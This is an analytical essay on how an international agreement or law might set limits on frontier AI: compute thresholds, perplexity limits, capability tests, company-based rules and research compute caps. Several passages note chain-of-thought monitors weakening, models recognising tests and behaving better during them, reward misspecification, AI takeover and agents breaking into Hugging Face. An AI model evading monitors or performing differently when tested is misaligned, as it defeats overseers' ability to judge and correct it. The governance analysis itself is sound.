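The definition of a group has to stop people from splitting a large cluster into small ones. Scher and colleagues count chips as one group if they are in the same place, if they are networked to work on a task together, or if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. The definition also covers a group whose memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, even if its speed does not. This is meant to prevent someone from training one model across many small sites. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would count if they were in the same building.

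A threshold of 16 chips would be hard to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably identify a data centre of about 10,000 H100s by its large cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from the outside. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. MIRI itself says that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

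The size of a hidden cluster determines how quickly it could break the ban. At 40 per cent use, 10,000 H100s would perform 10^24 operations in about three days, 1,000 would need a month and 100 would need nearly ten months. Inspectors who could find only the largest sites would have little hope of enforcing a limit of 10^24. If the limit were 10^27, the same 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach it, and satellites alone might be enough for enforcement. The lower limit gives a greater margin against dangerous systems, but enforcing it depends much more on informants, sales records and the tracking of every new chip.

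Miotti and Aguirre also combine compute lines with hardware lines, but their hardware lines are much larger. Miotti's licensing line of 10^17 operations a second corresponds to about 100 H100s, and Aguirre's of 10^18 to about 1,000. At 40 per cent use, a cluster at Miotti's line would take nearly eight years to reach the training compute that needs a licence, and one at Aguirre's line would take about nine and a half months. Someone with hardware just below Aguirre's line could therefore train above 10^25 FLOP without a licence within a year. The reporting line in President Biden's executive order was larger still. Ansari gives it as 10^20 operations a second, with fast networking, which is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s.

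### Lines in law and in bills

The compute lines in current laws mostly trigger paperwork. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share core requirements for safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, and that a federal discussion draft defines a frontier model in largely the same way as they do. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, uses 10^26 operations, as do California and New York, so the Illinois line is presumably 10^26 as well.

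| Law or bill | Compute line | What the line triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, an indicative figure in the European Commission's guidelines | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports, and safety frameworks for large developers |
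| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Presumably 10^26 operations | Safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports, and audits for larger developers |
| Anthropic's leaked draft bill | None reported | Safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, outside evaluation |

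Most of these laws and bills add a revenue or spending test, so that a small company above the compute line has fewer duties. Deadlines for reporting incidents also vary. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York gives developers 72 hours, while California and the EU's code of practice set deadlines according to the incident's severity.

None of the three hypothetical models would reach the American threshold. A model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens would need more than a trillion parameters to reach it. In Europe, all three would count as general-purpose models if they generate language, and the largest would be presumed under the Act to pose systemic risk. A European developer can therefore have duties for a model that an American competitor could train without telling anyone, though neither would have to stop training.

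The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a limit. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. The compute threshold determines whose models can be suspended, but the suspension itself depends on evidence about the particular model. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September and that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November.

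Anthropic's draft has the same structure but makes it harder for the government to block a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than a billion dollars of damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model.

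*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says this would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. CNA's report that Washington made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, without any such law, gives this some support. After similar criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

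Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes another reporting threshold, proposed in a 2025 bill. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a federal evaluation programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and the model's parameters. These duties are heavy, but a developer who complied could still train the model.

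### Why the proposals differ a thousandfold

Comparing these thresholds is misleading without also comparing the duties they trigger. At 10^25 FLOP, one international proposal would ban training, two others would start requiring licences, and Europe starts requiring risk assessment. Since a ban set too low does far more harm than a reporting threshold set too low, the same person can reasonably support a reporting threshold at 10^25 and a ban at 10^27.

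This does not explain why the strict limits themselves range from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold difference. If a developer increased parameters and tokens in equal proportion, a model at the upper limit would have about 32 times as many of each as a model at the lower one. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, they would take more than six years to make up the difference.

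The proposed lines differ partly because their drafters have different aims. MIRI points out that someone worried about job losses would want no model to surpass today's, because even a small improvement could put more people out of work. MIRI's own aim is to prevent superintelligence, which would in principle permit a higher line, since the dangerous level is probably above today's best models. A drafter who wants to rule out only the most extreme systems and rely on licences for the rest can set the line higher still. The wide licensed range between 10^25 and 10^27 in Miotti's and Aguirre's schemes fits that approach.

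The rest of the disagreement comes from what people infer from existing models. One drafter may reason that developers have trained models at 10^25 FLOP without disaster, so dangerous models must require more compute. MIRI also believed that the frontier models of 2025 were safe in the relevant sense, but it set its ban below them because it doubted that anyone could test a model well enough to know how close it was to being dangerous, and because it expected later models to be more capable for the same compute. The disagreement is therefore partly about which models are safe and partly about how much margin to leave.

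MIRI's case for a margin seems stronger on this point. A model that has caused no disaster shows that one developer, using the methods of the time, produced a tolerable system with that much compute. It is weaker evidence about what another developer could produce with the same compute two years later. MIRI wrote before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and someone drafting an agreement now might be less willing to accept that the strongest existing models are safe.

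But a margin justifies a line at 10^24 only if the parties can enforce it, and a line that low is hard to enforce. If an agreement banned training above 10^24 but could detect only clusters of 10,000 chips, it would stop honest developers, but a cheat with a cluster that size could cross the line in three days. A ban at 10^25 would give inspectors a month to notice the same cluster. Whether that is worth a tenfold smaller margin depends on how many undeclared chips there are. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million of the some 20 million chips produced cannot be traced to an owner.

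## Drawing the line by measured capability or by company

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, and many used far less. Anthropic disclosed this on 4 December, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The California and New York laws and the FRONTIER Act all set their compute thresholds at 10^26 operations. If regulators count operations as Anthropic does, most of a leading laboratory's recent models fall below those thresholds. Drafters could lower the compute threshold, measure what a model can do instead, or cover every developer above a certain size, whatever it trains.

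### Pachocki's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) would compare models by how well they predict text. He describes modern AI development as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large dataset, and he thinks most other techniques only harness the intelligence this produces. If he is right, better prediction is an early sign that new abilities are coming, even before anyone knows what they are.

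His measure is perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in a test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. The average is the log-perplexity, also known as the cross-entropy loss, and its unit is the nat per token. For a text of three tokens to which a model assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the log-perplexity is

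L = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.77

Perplexity itself is e^L, here about 2.15. On average the model is as uncertain as someone guessing among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the values that Pachocki attached to particular abilities. The perplexity column below is calculated from the log-perplexity using the formula above.

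| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| One of these recent models | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
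| None yet announced | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, of an unknown kind |

The last row is a forecast. Pachocki extrapolates from recent progress and expects another jump somewhere in that window, but he says he does not know what the new abilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. In mathematics, for example, OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the important results began to arrive only after it moved to the model at about 0.76. He thinks AI research could change as suddenly, perhaps as soon as 2027.

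Pachocki therefore wants the common limits to be based on "perplexity and other measurements", and each limit to stay in force until researchers reach a stated milestone in overseeing AI systems. Reaching it would allow development up to the next limit, which would have its own milestone. His one example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs or people that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs of deception or forbidden plans. These monitors work only as long as the model writes down what it is actually doing, and he expects such checks to get worse as models improve.

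Pachocki does not specify the value of the first limit, its starting date, the other measurements, or how good a successor to today's monitors would have to be. He expects trouble in the window from 0.68 to 0.70, which might suggest a limit slightly above it, but he does not say so. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that he also names nobody to judge whether a developer has crossed a limit. Without such a judge, each company would decide for itself whether it had met the milestone, just when it most wanted to continue.

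### Scores from different companies

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. A model that uses shorter tokens has less to predict at each step, so its log-perplexity is lower even if it predicts the whole text no better. Davidmanheim's objection about Anthropic's models is based on this difference in tokens.

The remedy is to divide by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. If L is the log-perplexity in nats per token and b is the average number of bytes per token, then

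bits per byte = L / (b × ln 2)

In an invented example, Model A scores 0.80 nats per token with tokens averaging 4.4 bytes, and Model B scores 0.72 with tokens averaging 3.6 bytes.

- Model A: 0.80 / (4.4 × 0.693) = 0.262 bits per byte
- Model B: 0.72 / (3.6 × 0.693) = 0.289 bits per byte

B is a worse predictor than A, since it needs about 10 per cent more bits to encode the same text. Yet under a common limit of 0.70 nats per token, B appears to be almost at the limit while A appears to have plenty of room. If 0.70 is the right limit for A, the equivalent for B is 0.70 × 3.6 / 4.4, or about 0.57. Applying 0.70 to both would stop B's developer at a level that A's developer had already passed.

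Three OpenAI employees soon replied that nobody had made a specific proposal yet and that the adjustment was easy. It is easy, as the formula shows. Davidmanheim's remaining complaint, which is as much about courtesy as about math, is that a company wanting a common rule should not leave its rivals to explain why the first version is unfair to them.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, describes an existing comparison between companies. Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two numbers are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokeniser and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the result, suggested bits per byte for companies without that advantage. Even the numbers for OpenAI's own models may not all be comparable,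 because the company changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published curve does not correct for this.

Measuring bits per byte still requires choosing a text. A developer that trains on a great deal of code will do better on OpenAI's snapshot than one that trains mostly on books, whatever their models' general ability. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could assemble a shared test set without much trouble. But the third party would have to expect that developers facing a limit will lobby for texts their models predict poorly, because they want to look less capable. This reverses the incentive on ordinary benchmarks, where developers want to look good and may be tempted to train on the answers.

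### Abilities that the score misses

Reinforcement learning creates a larger problem. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's own curve. He calls the loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

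The figures that IT之家 reports from his reply undermine the case for a limit based on perplexity alone. They compare each model's log-perplexity with its score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. GPT-4o and o1 both have a log-perplexity of about 0.904 and o3 has 0.902, but their index scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them, at 0.876, but scores only 137. A ban on models below 0.88 would therefore have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost equal losses, but their index scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

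thezvi notes that OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Had developers agreed in 2023 on a limit somewhat below GPT-4's score, OpenAI could have kept to it and still built nearly all the reasoning models of that period.

Pachocki concedes the point. Mint's *Explained* quotes four weaknesses of his measure, one of which is that chain-of-thought reasoning leads to "a drastic increase in capabilities" without lowering perplexity. He would presumably reply that reasoning only became productive once GPT-4's base model was good enough, and that the next surprise will again come from a better base model. OpenAI's history fits this explanation, but also others. As thezvi says of the mathematical results, everything at OpenAI was improving at once, so their timing does not show that lower perplexity caused them. A better test would apply the same reinforcement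 learning to base models of different quality and see where each ability appears.

Even if Pachocki is right about the next surprise, existing base models may be enough to build more capable systems despite the limit. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training them could produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build those systems. Kaplan warns that developers under a limit would rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score or other goals its developer never intended.

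A second weakness on Pachocki's list affects every limit after the first. Some text is unpredictable in principle, so the log-perplexity cannot fall to zero, but nobody knows how low it can go. A developer that moves from 0.70 to 0.68 removes a fifth of the remaining error if the floor for OpenAI's test set is 0.60, but only a fifteenth if the floor is 0.40. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger gains in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits would become more permissive as models approached it.

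Companies could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token with a Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm makes its perplexity infinite. A developer could cheat more subtly by using very low probabilities instead of zero. If one token in a thousand contains a Z and the model gives each of these a probability of one in ten billion, they add 0.001 × 23, or 0.023, to the model's average loss. That would raise a model from 0.69 to about 0.71, back over a limit of 0.70, while leaving it almost as useful.

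Auditors would probably notice a missing letter. To catch less obvious tricks, Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. They worry more about honestly ambiguous cases, such as a company starting to train its models to predict several tokens at once. Davidmanheim thinks a base model's perplexity is harder to game than most other measures, though trivial to spoil on purpose.

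Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, with an independent judge, because they expect even a limit with loopholes to slow development and give people a standard they can fix later. That seems reasonable for a first step among companies that mostly trust one another. But if it were the only limit in a frontier agreement, it would leave post-training unrestricted, which has produced most of the recent gains.

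### Testing for dangerous abilities

Kaplan would rely more on measurements of finished models. According to IT之家, he suggests combining capability indices with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI is speeding up AI research, and placing auditors inside the companies. Direct tests measure the ability that the parties fear. For example, a tester can build a computer network and see whether a model can break into it.

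But a capability test needs a model to test, so by the time it shows that the model is too dangerous, the developer has already paid for the training and someone could steal the model. Developers can reduce this problem by testing copies saved during training and stopping when the results look bad. Perplexity is more convenient because a developer can forecast it from smaller runs and watch it fall during the large one. No comparable forecast exists for most dangerous abilities, and a saved copy that fails a hacking test today may pass after a month of reinforcement learning.

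The AI Futures Project avoids part of the difficulty by regulating what companies do with a capable model. One of its options caps the capability of the models that a company may use to automate its own research. To apply the cap in practice, it suggests allowing only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. A model completed in January 2027 could then help with research from October. An auditor would need to establish when the model was completed and what it was used for, which is easier than measuring how capable it is. The drawback is that the rule imposes the same delay on a breakthrough as on a minor update.

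Another of its options would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would set a maximum, for example less than a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month. That example is far from strict, because a company that stayed at the limit for a year would run a risk of about 11 per cent (1 − 0.99^12). The AI Futures Project considers a well-run version the ideal system but admits that risk assessment is subjective, which leaves room for incompetence or malice by governments.

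A capability index is less subjective, but the way it is calculated can change. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical method for the Epoch Capabilities Index that improves its estimates of uncertainty. If a treaty forbade models scoring above 160, a new method could change overnight which models are legal. Anthropic also uses its own version, so "the index" may already mean two things. An agreement would need to fix the method and the set of tests, and say who may change them. The parties could not keep the same tests for long, though, because old tests eventually become too easy to tell strong models apart. The AI Futures Project also wants some tests kept private, since developers can train for the public ones.

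A poor test result gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, because it shows what one group of testers could get the model to do with the tools and time they had. A developer whose model is close to the limit has no reason to help them do better. The model may also perform below its ability. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when they are being tested, and Kaplan sees the same difficulty in Anthropic's recent results. The company's automated score for misaligned behaviour falls as models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Some of this improvement may occur because larger models are better at recognising a test and behave well during it.

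Using capability tests to decide exemptions has another drawback. A developer can show that its weak model is harmless only by testing it, so the exemption saves it nothing until the tests are over. That is tolerable for a laboratory with a billion-dollar model, but it would be absurd to require it of a student. Regulators therefore need a cheaper measure to determine which developers must run the tests.

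### Covering the developer instead of the model

That cheaper measure could be the size of the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a frontier law should apply to large AI companies as such. They suggest a trigger such as a company's total annual spending on AI research and development or on compute.

One argument for covering companies rather than models is that a model-based trigger misses some sources of risk. A powerful AI system now often combines several models with other software, and its abilities depend on that software and on how much computing power it uses when it runs, so no single training run accounts for them. Some dangers have nothing to do with a model's properties. A spy can steal a company's valuable research secrets, or an employee can sabotage the systems that keep its models under control. A law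 that covers companies can require precautions against both, which would fit poorly in a law that covers models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that anyone can keep a model-based trigger up to date. California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Critics said the bill would reach far beyond the frontier as compute became cheaper, so its sponsors added the $100 million minimum for training costs. A legislature could instead let an agency revise the trigger, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the agency to struggle. They prefer the approach of American financial and insurance law, where regulators supervise the firms that sell risky products and the products change quickly. By their count, only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each.

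The case for drawing the line by company is strong for duties of disclosure and care. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks, and a regulator that supervises a whole company will learn more than one that sees only a form for each model. They think rules about models should be part of a wider supervision of the developer. They leave narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, outside their scheme.

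Drawing the line by company works less well for a limit on training. A ban has to specify which training it covers, and "anything by a large company" is too broad. A company's size can determine whether inspectors look at its work, but not which of its models exceeds the limit.

### Revenue and spending tests

American lawmakers have so far mostly added a company test to a compute threshold instead of replacing the threshold. California's SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. If affiliates' revenue did not count, a large company could avoid those duties by moving its training to a subsidiary that sells nothing. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a test of $100 million in compute costs for training frontier models, and later amendments replaced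 that test with a $500 million revenue test like California's.

The usual argument for these tests is the fixed-cost argument. OpenAI (2025) made it in a letter asking California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to spare smaller developers from state rules that duplicate others. In the same letter, OpenAI also sought relief for large developers, asking California to treat frontier developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice.

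Revenue is a fair measure of a company's ability to pay for paperwork but a poor measure of danger. A new laboratory that raised $3 billion from investors and spent two years training models without selling anything would count as small throughout under a revenue test. The test can also lag behind a company's growth. A company with $400 million of revenue in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would stay below California's line until January 2028, although it may have been at the frontier for a year and a half by then. These faults are minor when the exemption concerns audits or published safety plans, but in an agreement that limited capability, they would encourage investors to fund laboratories with little revenue, which the agreement would leave unrestricted.

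Spending is closer to the activity that causes the risk, because a laboratory cannot train a large model without paying for chips, electricity and staff. A spending test covers a company from the start, even if it has no customers. A cumulative test, such as the one New York first adopted, also covers a developer that splits its work into many runs of moderate size. However, accounts need interpretation, because a company that owns its chips may record a much lower cost for the same run than one that rents them, and a cloud provider may give a partner computing time in exchange for shares.

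### Capping a company's research

A spending test determines which companies an agreement covers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would also apply the agreement's limit to the company, by capping the share of its computing power that goes to improving AI capabilities. The rest would be left for customers, safety research and monitoring.

First the company logs and classifies every job on its chips. Work counts as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor checks them. In the proposal's illustration, a company cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Much of the freed compute could therefore earn money, which makes the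 cap cheaper than switching off the chips.

In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They say this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to set up a more durable regime. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any detail, so the one-year figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

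Because the cap applies to compute, it covers work that a limit on models cannot, such as experiments with new methods, the production of training data and reinforcement learning. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, prefers compute caps to limits on models because a company barred from training a better model can still keep discovering how to train one.

Dean and Larsen devote an appendix to how such pacing could apply to frontier companies alone. The arithmetic of the cap restricts where the exemption line can lie. Let a covered company have total compute T, of which it may use 0.15T for capabilities research. An exempt company with total compute E keeps spending 64 per cent, as in the illustration. The two do equal amounts of research when

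0.64 × E = 0.15 × T, so E ≈ 0.23 × T

An exempt company with less than a quarter of the leader's compute could thus match the leader's research. To keep exempt companies to no more than half the leader's research, the parties would have to cover everyone with more than about 12 per cent of the leader's compute. A stricter cap requires a lower exemption line. Under a cap of 5 per cent, an exempt company could match the leader's research with 8 per cent of the leader's compute, and the agreement would soon include companies that nobody now calls frontier developers.

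Equal compute does not mean equal results, since the leader probably has better methods and a stronger model to help with the work. This gives a drafter some room to exempt less capable companies, but the risk of cheating reduces it. The forms of evasion that most worry Dean and Larsen include using outside compute and mislabelling capabilities research, and a covered company could use an exempt one to do work that the cap forbids. They think their basic method of disclosure could not withstand determined cheating, though further measures might hold the error to about 6 per cent. An exemption would need a rule that counts research done for a covered company towards that company's cap, wherever the research takes place.

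### Hard cases

A firm of 40 people with a budget of $30 million could download a strong open-weight model and use reinforcement learning to make it exceptionally good at hacking. Revenue and spending tests would both exempt the firm. A perplexity limit would too, if the original base model was within the limit, because the limit applies to the base model's score, which the firm has not changed. A compute threshold would cover the firm only if the original developer's training compute counted toward the firm's total. A hacking test would reveal the danger, but only if someone had a reason to run it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works because frontier systems are expensive to build, but they are less expensive for anyone willing to start from a published base model.

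A supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue poses the opposite problem. It trains hundreds of small models to forecast demand and plan deliveries. A test based only on revenue would make it one of the most heavily regulated AI developers in the world, which is why California also requires a model above its compute line. A spending test might also cover the chain if its many small projects added up to a large sum. Compute, perplexity and capability tests would all correctly exempt its models. Including the chain by mistake does little harm if it only has to file a yearly report. But under a 15 per cent cap on capabilities research, it might have to stop most of its training for no benefit to anyone.

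The hardest case is a government laboratory. It has no revenue, so a revenue test exempts it even if it owns the best model in the world. Its spending may be secret or scattered across several ministries. Perplexity and capability tests require access to the model, which a military laboratory will resist more than any company would. A compute test works best, because foreign inspectors can at least look for the data centre and estimate how much computation its chips could have done. A domestic law on companies can ignore such laboratories, but a treaty has to cover them, because if it exempted developers without revenue, a government could escape it by moving its best researchers into a public institute.

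No single measure handles all three cases. The most defensible combination for a frontier agreement seems to be using compute or spending to decide whom inspectors visit, and perplexity and tests of dangerous abilities to decide whether a particular model may go further. Revenue is useful for sparing small companies the cost of paperwork, but it should not exempt anyone from a limit.

| Measure | Known before training? | Verifiable from outside? | Stable over time? | Whom does it wrongly exempt? |
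|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Partly, from the number of chips and how long they ran | The count is, but the capability it buys grows | Developers with unusually efficient methods, and makers of dangerous narrow models |
| Perplexity | Only as a forecast, though developers can follow it during training | Only with access to the base model and an agreed test text | Yes on a fixed text, but small gains may matter more near the floor | Developers who raise ability by reinforcement learning |
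| Tests of capability | No | For released models, yes; for internal ones, only with access | Only while the parties keep the same tests and method | Models that hide their ability, and models that nobody tests |
| Company revenue | Yes | Usually, from audited accounts | No, it follows sales and lags by up to a year | Well-funded laboratories without products, and state laboratories |
| Spending on AI research or compute | Yes, from budgets | Partly, with audits and a rough check against known chips | No, because a dollar buys more compute each year | Small firms that improve other developers' models, and states that hide their budgets |

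## How a fixed line goes out of date

A compute line in an agreement is a fixed number, but its meaning changes over time. Developers find better methods, so a model trained below the line can do what once took a run well above it. Computing power also gets cheaper, so companies far from the frontier begin to cross the line in ordinary business. The line can therefore come to exempt too much and cover too much, sometimes in the same year.

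### Better methods below the line

Let C₀ be the compute that some capability requires today, and suppose that methods improve by a factor of g each year. After t years, a developer needs only

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

The requirement therefore falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln g years.

| Yearly improvement (g) | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a hundredfold fall | Total fall after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
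| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 27-fold |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 216-fold |
| 60 | 7 months | 13 months | 216,000-fold |

If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, a line at 10^25 would keep it out of exempt models for about two years at the slowest of these rates and for seven months at the fastest.

The rates are very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold from three earlier works. MIRI cited the threefold rate, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, for its own threshold. The sixfold rate in the table only illustrates a pace somewhat above the lowest estimate.

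Estimates that differ by a factor of twenty are probably not measuring the same thing. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same log-perplexity but very different benchmark scores, so a study would find almost no progress between them if it measured prediction error, but a great deal if it used benchmark scores. What models can do should matter more in an agreement about dangerous abilities, so a threefold rate is probably too slow if it reflects prediction error alone. On the other hand, the developers just below a line may not have the best methods. Leading companies keep some of their methods secret, and some improvements may help only in very large runs, so exempt developers could progress more slowly than those at the frontier.

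The formula also shows how much margin a drafter would need. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at 10^27 FLOP today and the parties want a line that will last three years without revision. At the slowest rate of progress, they would have to set it 27 times lower, at about 4 × 10^25. At the fastest rate, they would have to set it at about 5 × 10^21, which is below the level at which Scher and colleagues would require even a report. Hardly anyone would sign an agreement with a ban that low. If progress is anywhere near the top of the range, no fixed number can serve for several years.

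### Stronger teachers and longer answers

The formula still assumes that a model's capability comes from the compute used to train it. Distillation weakens this link because a small model can learn from text that a stronger one has written. Internet text rarely shows how someone worked through a hard problem, but a strong model can write thousands of worked solutions on the developer's chosen subject, and a program can discard the wrong ones. The small model learns more from each token, so it needs fewer.

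Suppose a model with a trillion parameters generates 100 billion tokens, using about two operations per parameter per token, and a developer then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on those tokens.

- Writing the text: 2 × 10^12 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP
- Training the small model: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^11 = 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP

The second run would stay below the reporting level in Scher and colleagues' draft, although generating its training text took about 40 times as much compute as the run itself. Training the large model took far more still. A regulator could add the compute used to generate the text to the small model's total, but would then have to find out where the text came from, which a developer can easily hide.

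A distilled model usually remains weaker than its teacher, at least outside the subjects its developer chose, so distillation is better at spreading existing capability than at creating more. If an agreement held the frontier still, distillation would bring exempt models closer to it, but not necessarily past it.

An existing model can do more when it is run with more computation. Suppose a model solves a certain programming problem in one attempt out of a hundred, and a program can check whether a solution works. If the user runs 300 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent, with no change in training compute. Models that reason for longer before answering also use more computation to get better results, but with less waste.

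Barnett thinks this could force governments to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. But if dangerous results need a very large amount of computation, only big data centres can supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those. This offers some reassurance about the hardest tasks, because a model that succeeds once in a million attempts needs about three million attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds once in a hundred needs only about 300, which almost anyone could run.

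### When ordinary companies cross the line

At the prices MIRI uses, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million. That is a lot for a start-up but not unusual for a large bank or a well-funded software company. If the price of computation fell by 30 per cent a year (an invented figure), the same run would cost less than $2 million after five years.

David Sacks has made this the centre of his case against Anthropic's draft bill. On 17 October, the day after Politico reported on the draft, he asked on X whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but thought that the bill as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise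 Costs* (2026) reports his argument on 30 November, after Amodei's second essay, that the line would reach developers of much less capable systems, since leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times as much. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion piece that takes his side, also quotes him as writing that a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model of 10^25 FLOP "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime".

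The figure of 10^25 comes from Sacks's own account of the draft, and whether his objection holds depends on the draft's other conditions. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the June framework that the bill puts into legal form. That framework would cover a developer only if it trained very large models and also either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If the bill keeps the revenue or spending condition, a start-up with a $20 million budget has no duties under it, whatever model it fine-tunes. Without that condition, Sacks is right that a $10 million training run would bring in many companies that nobody thinks of as frontier developers.

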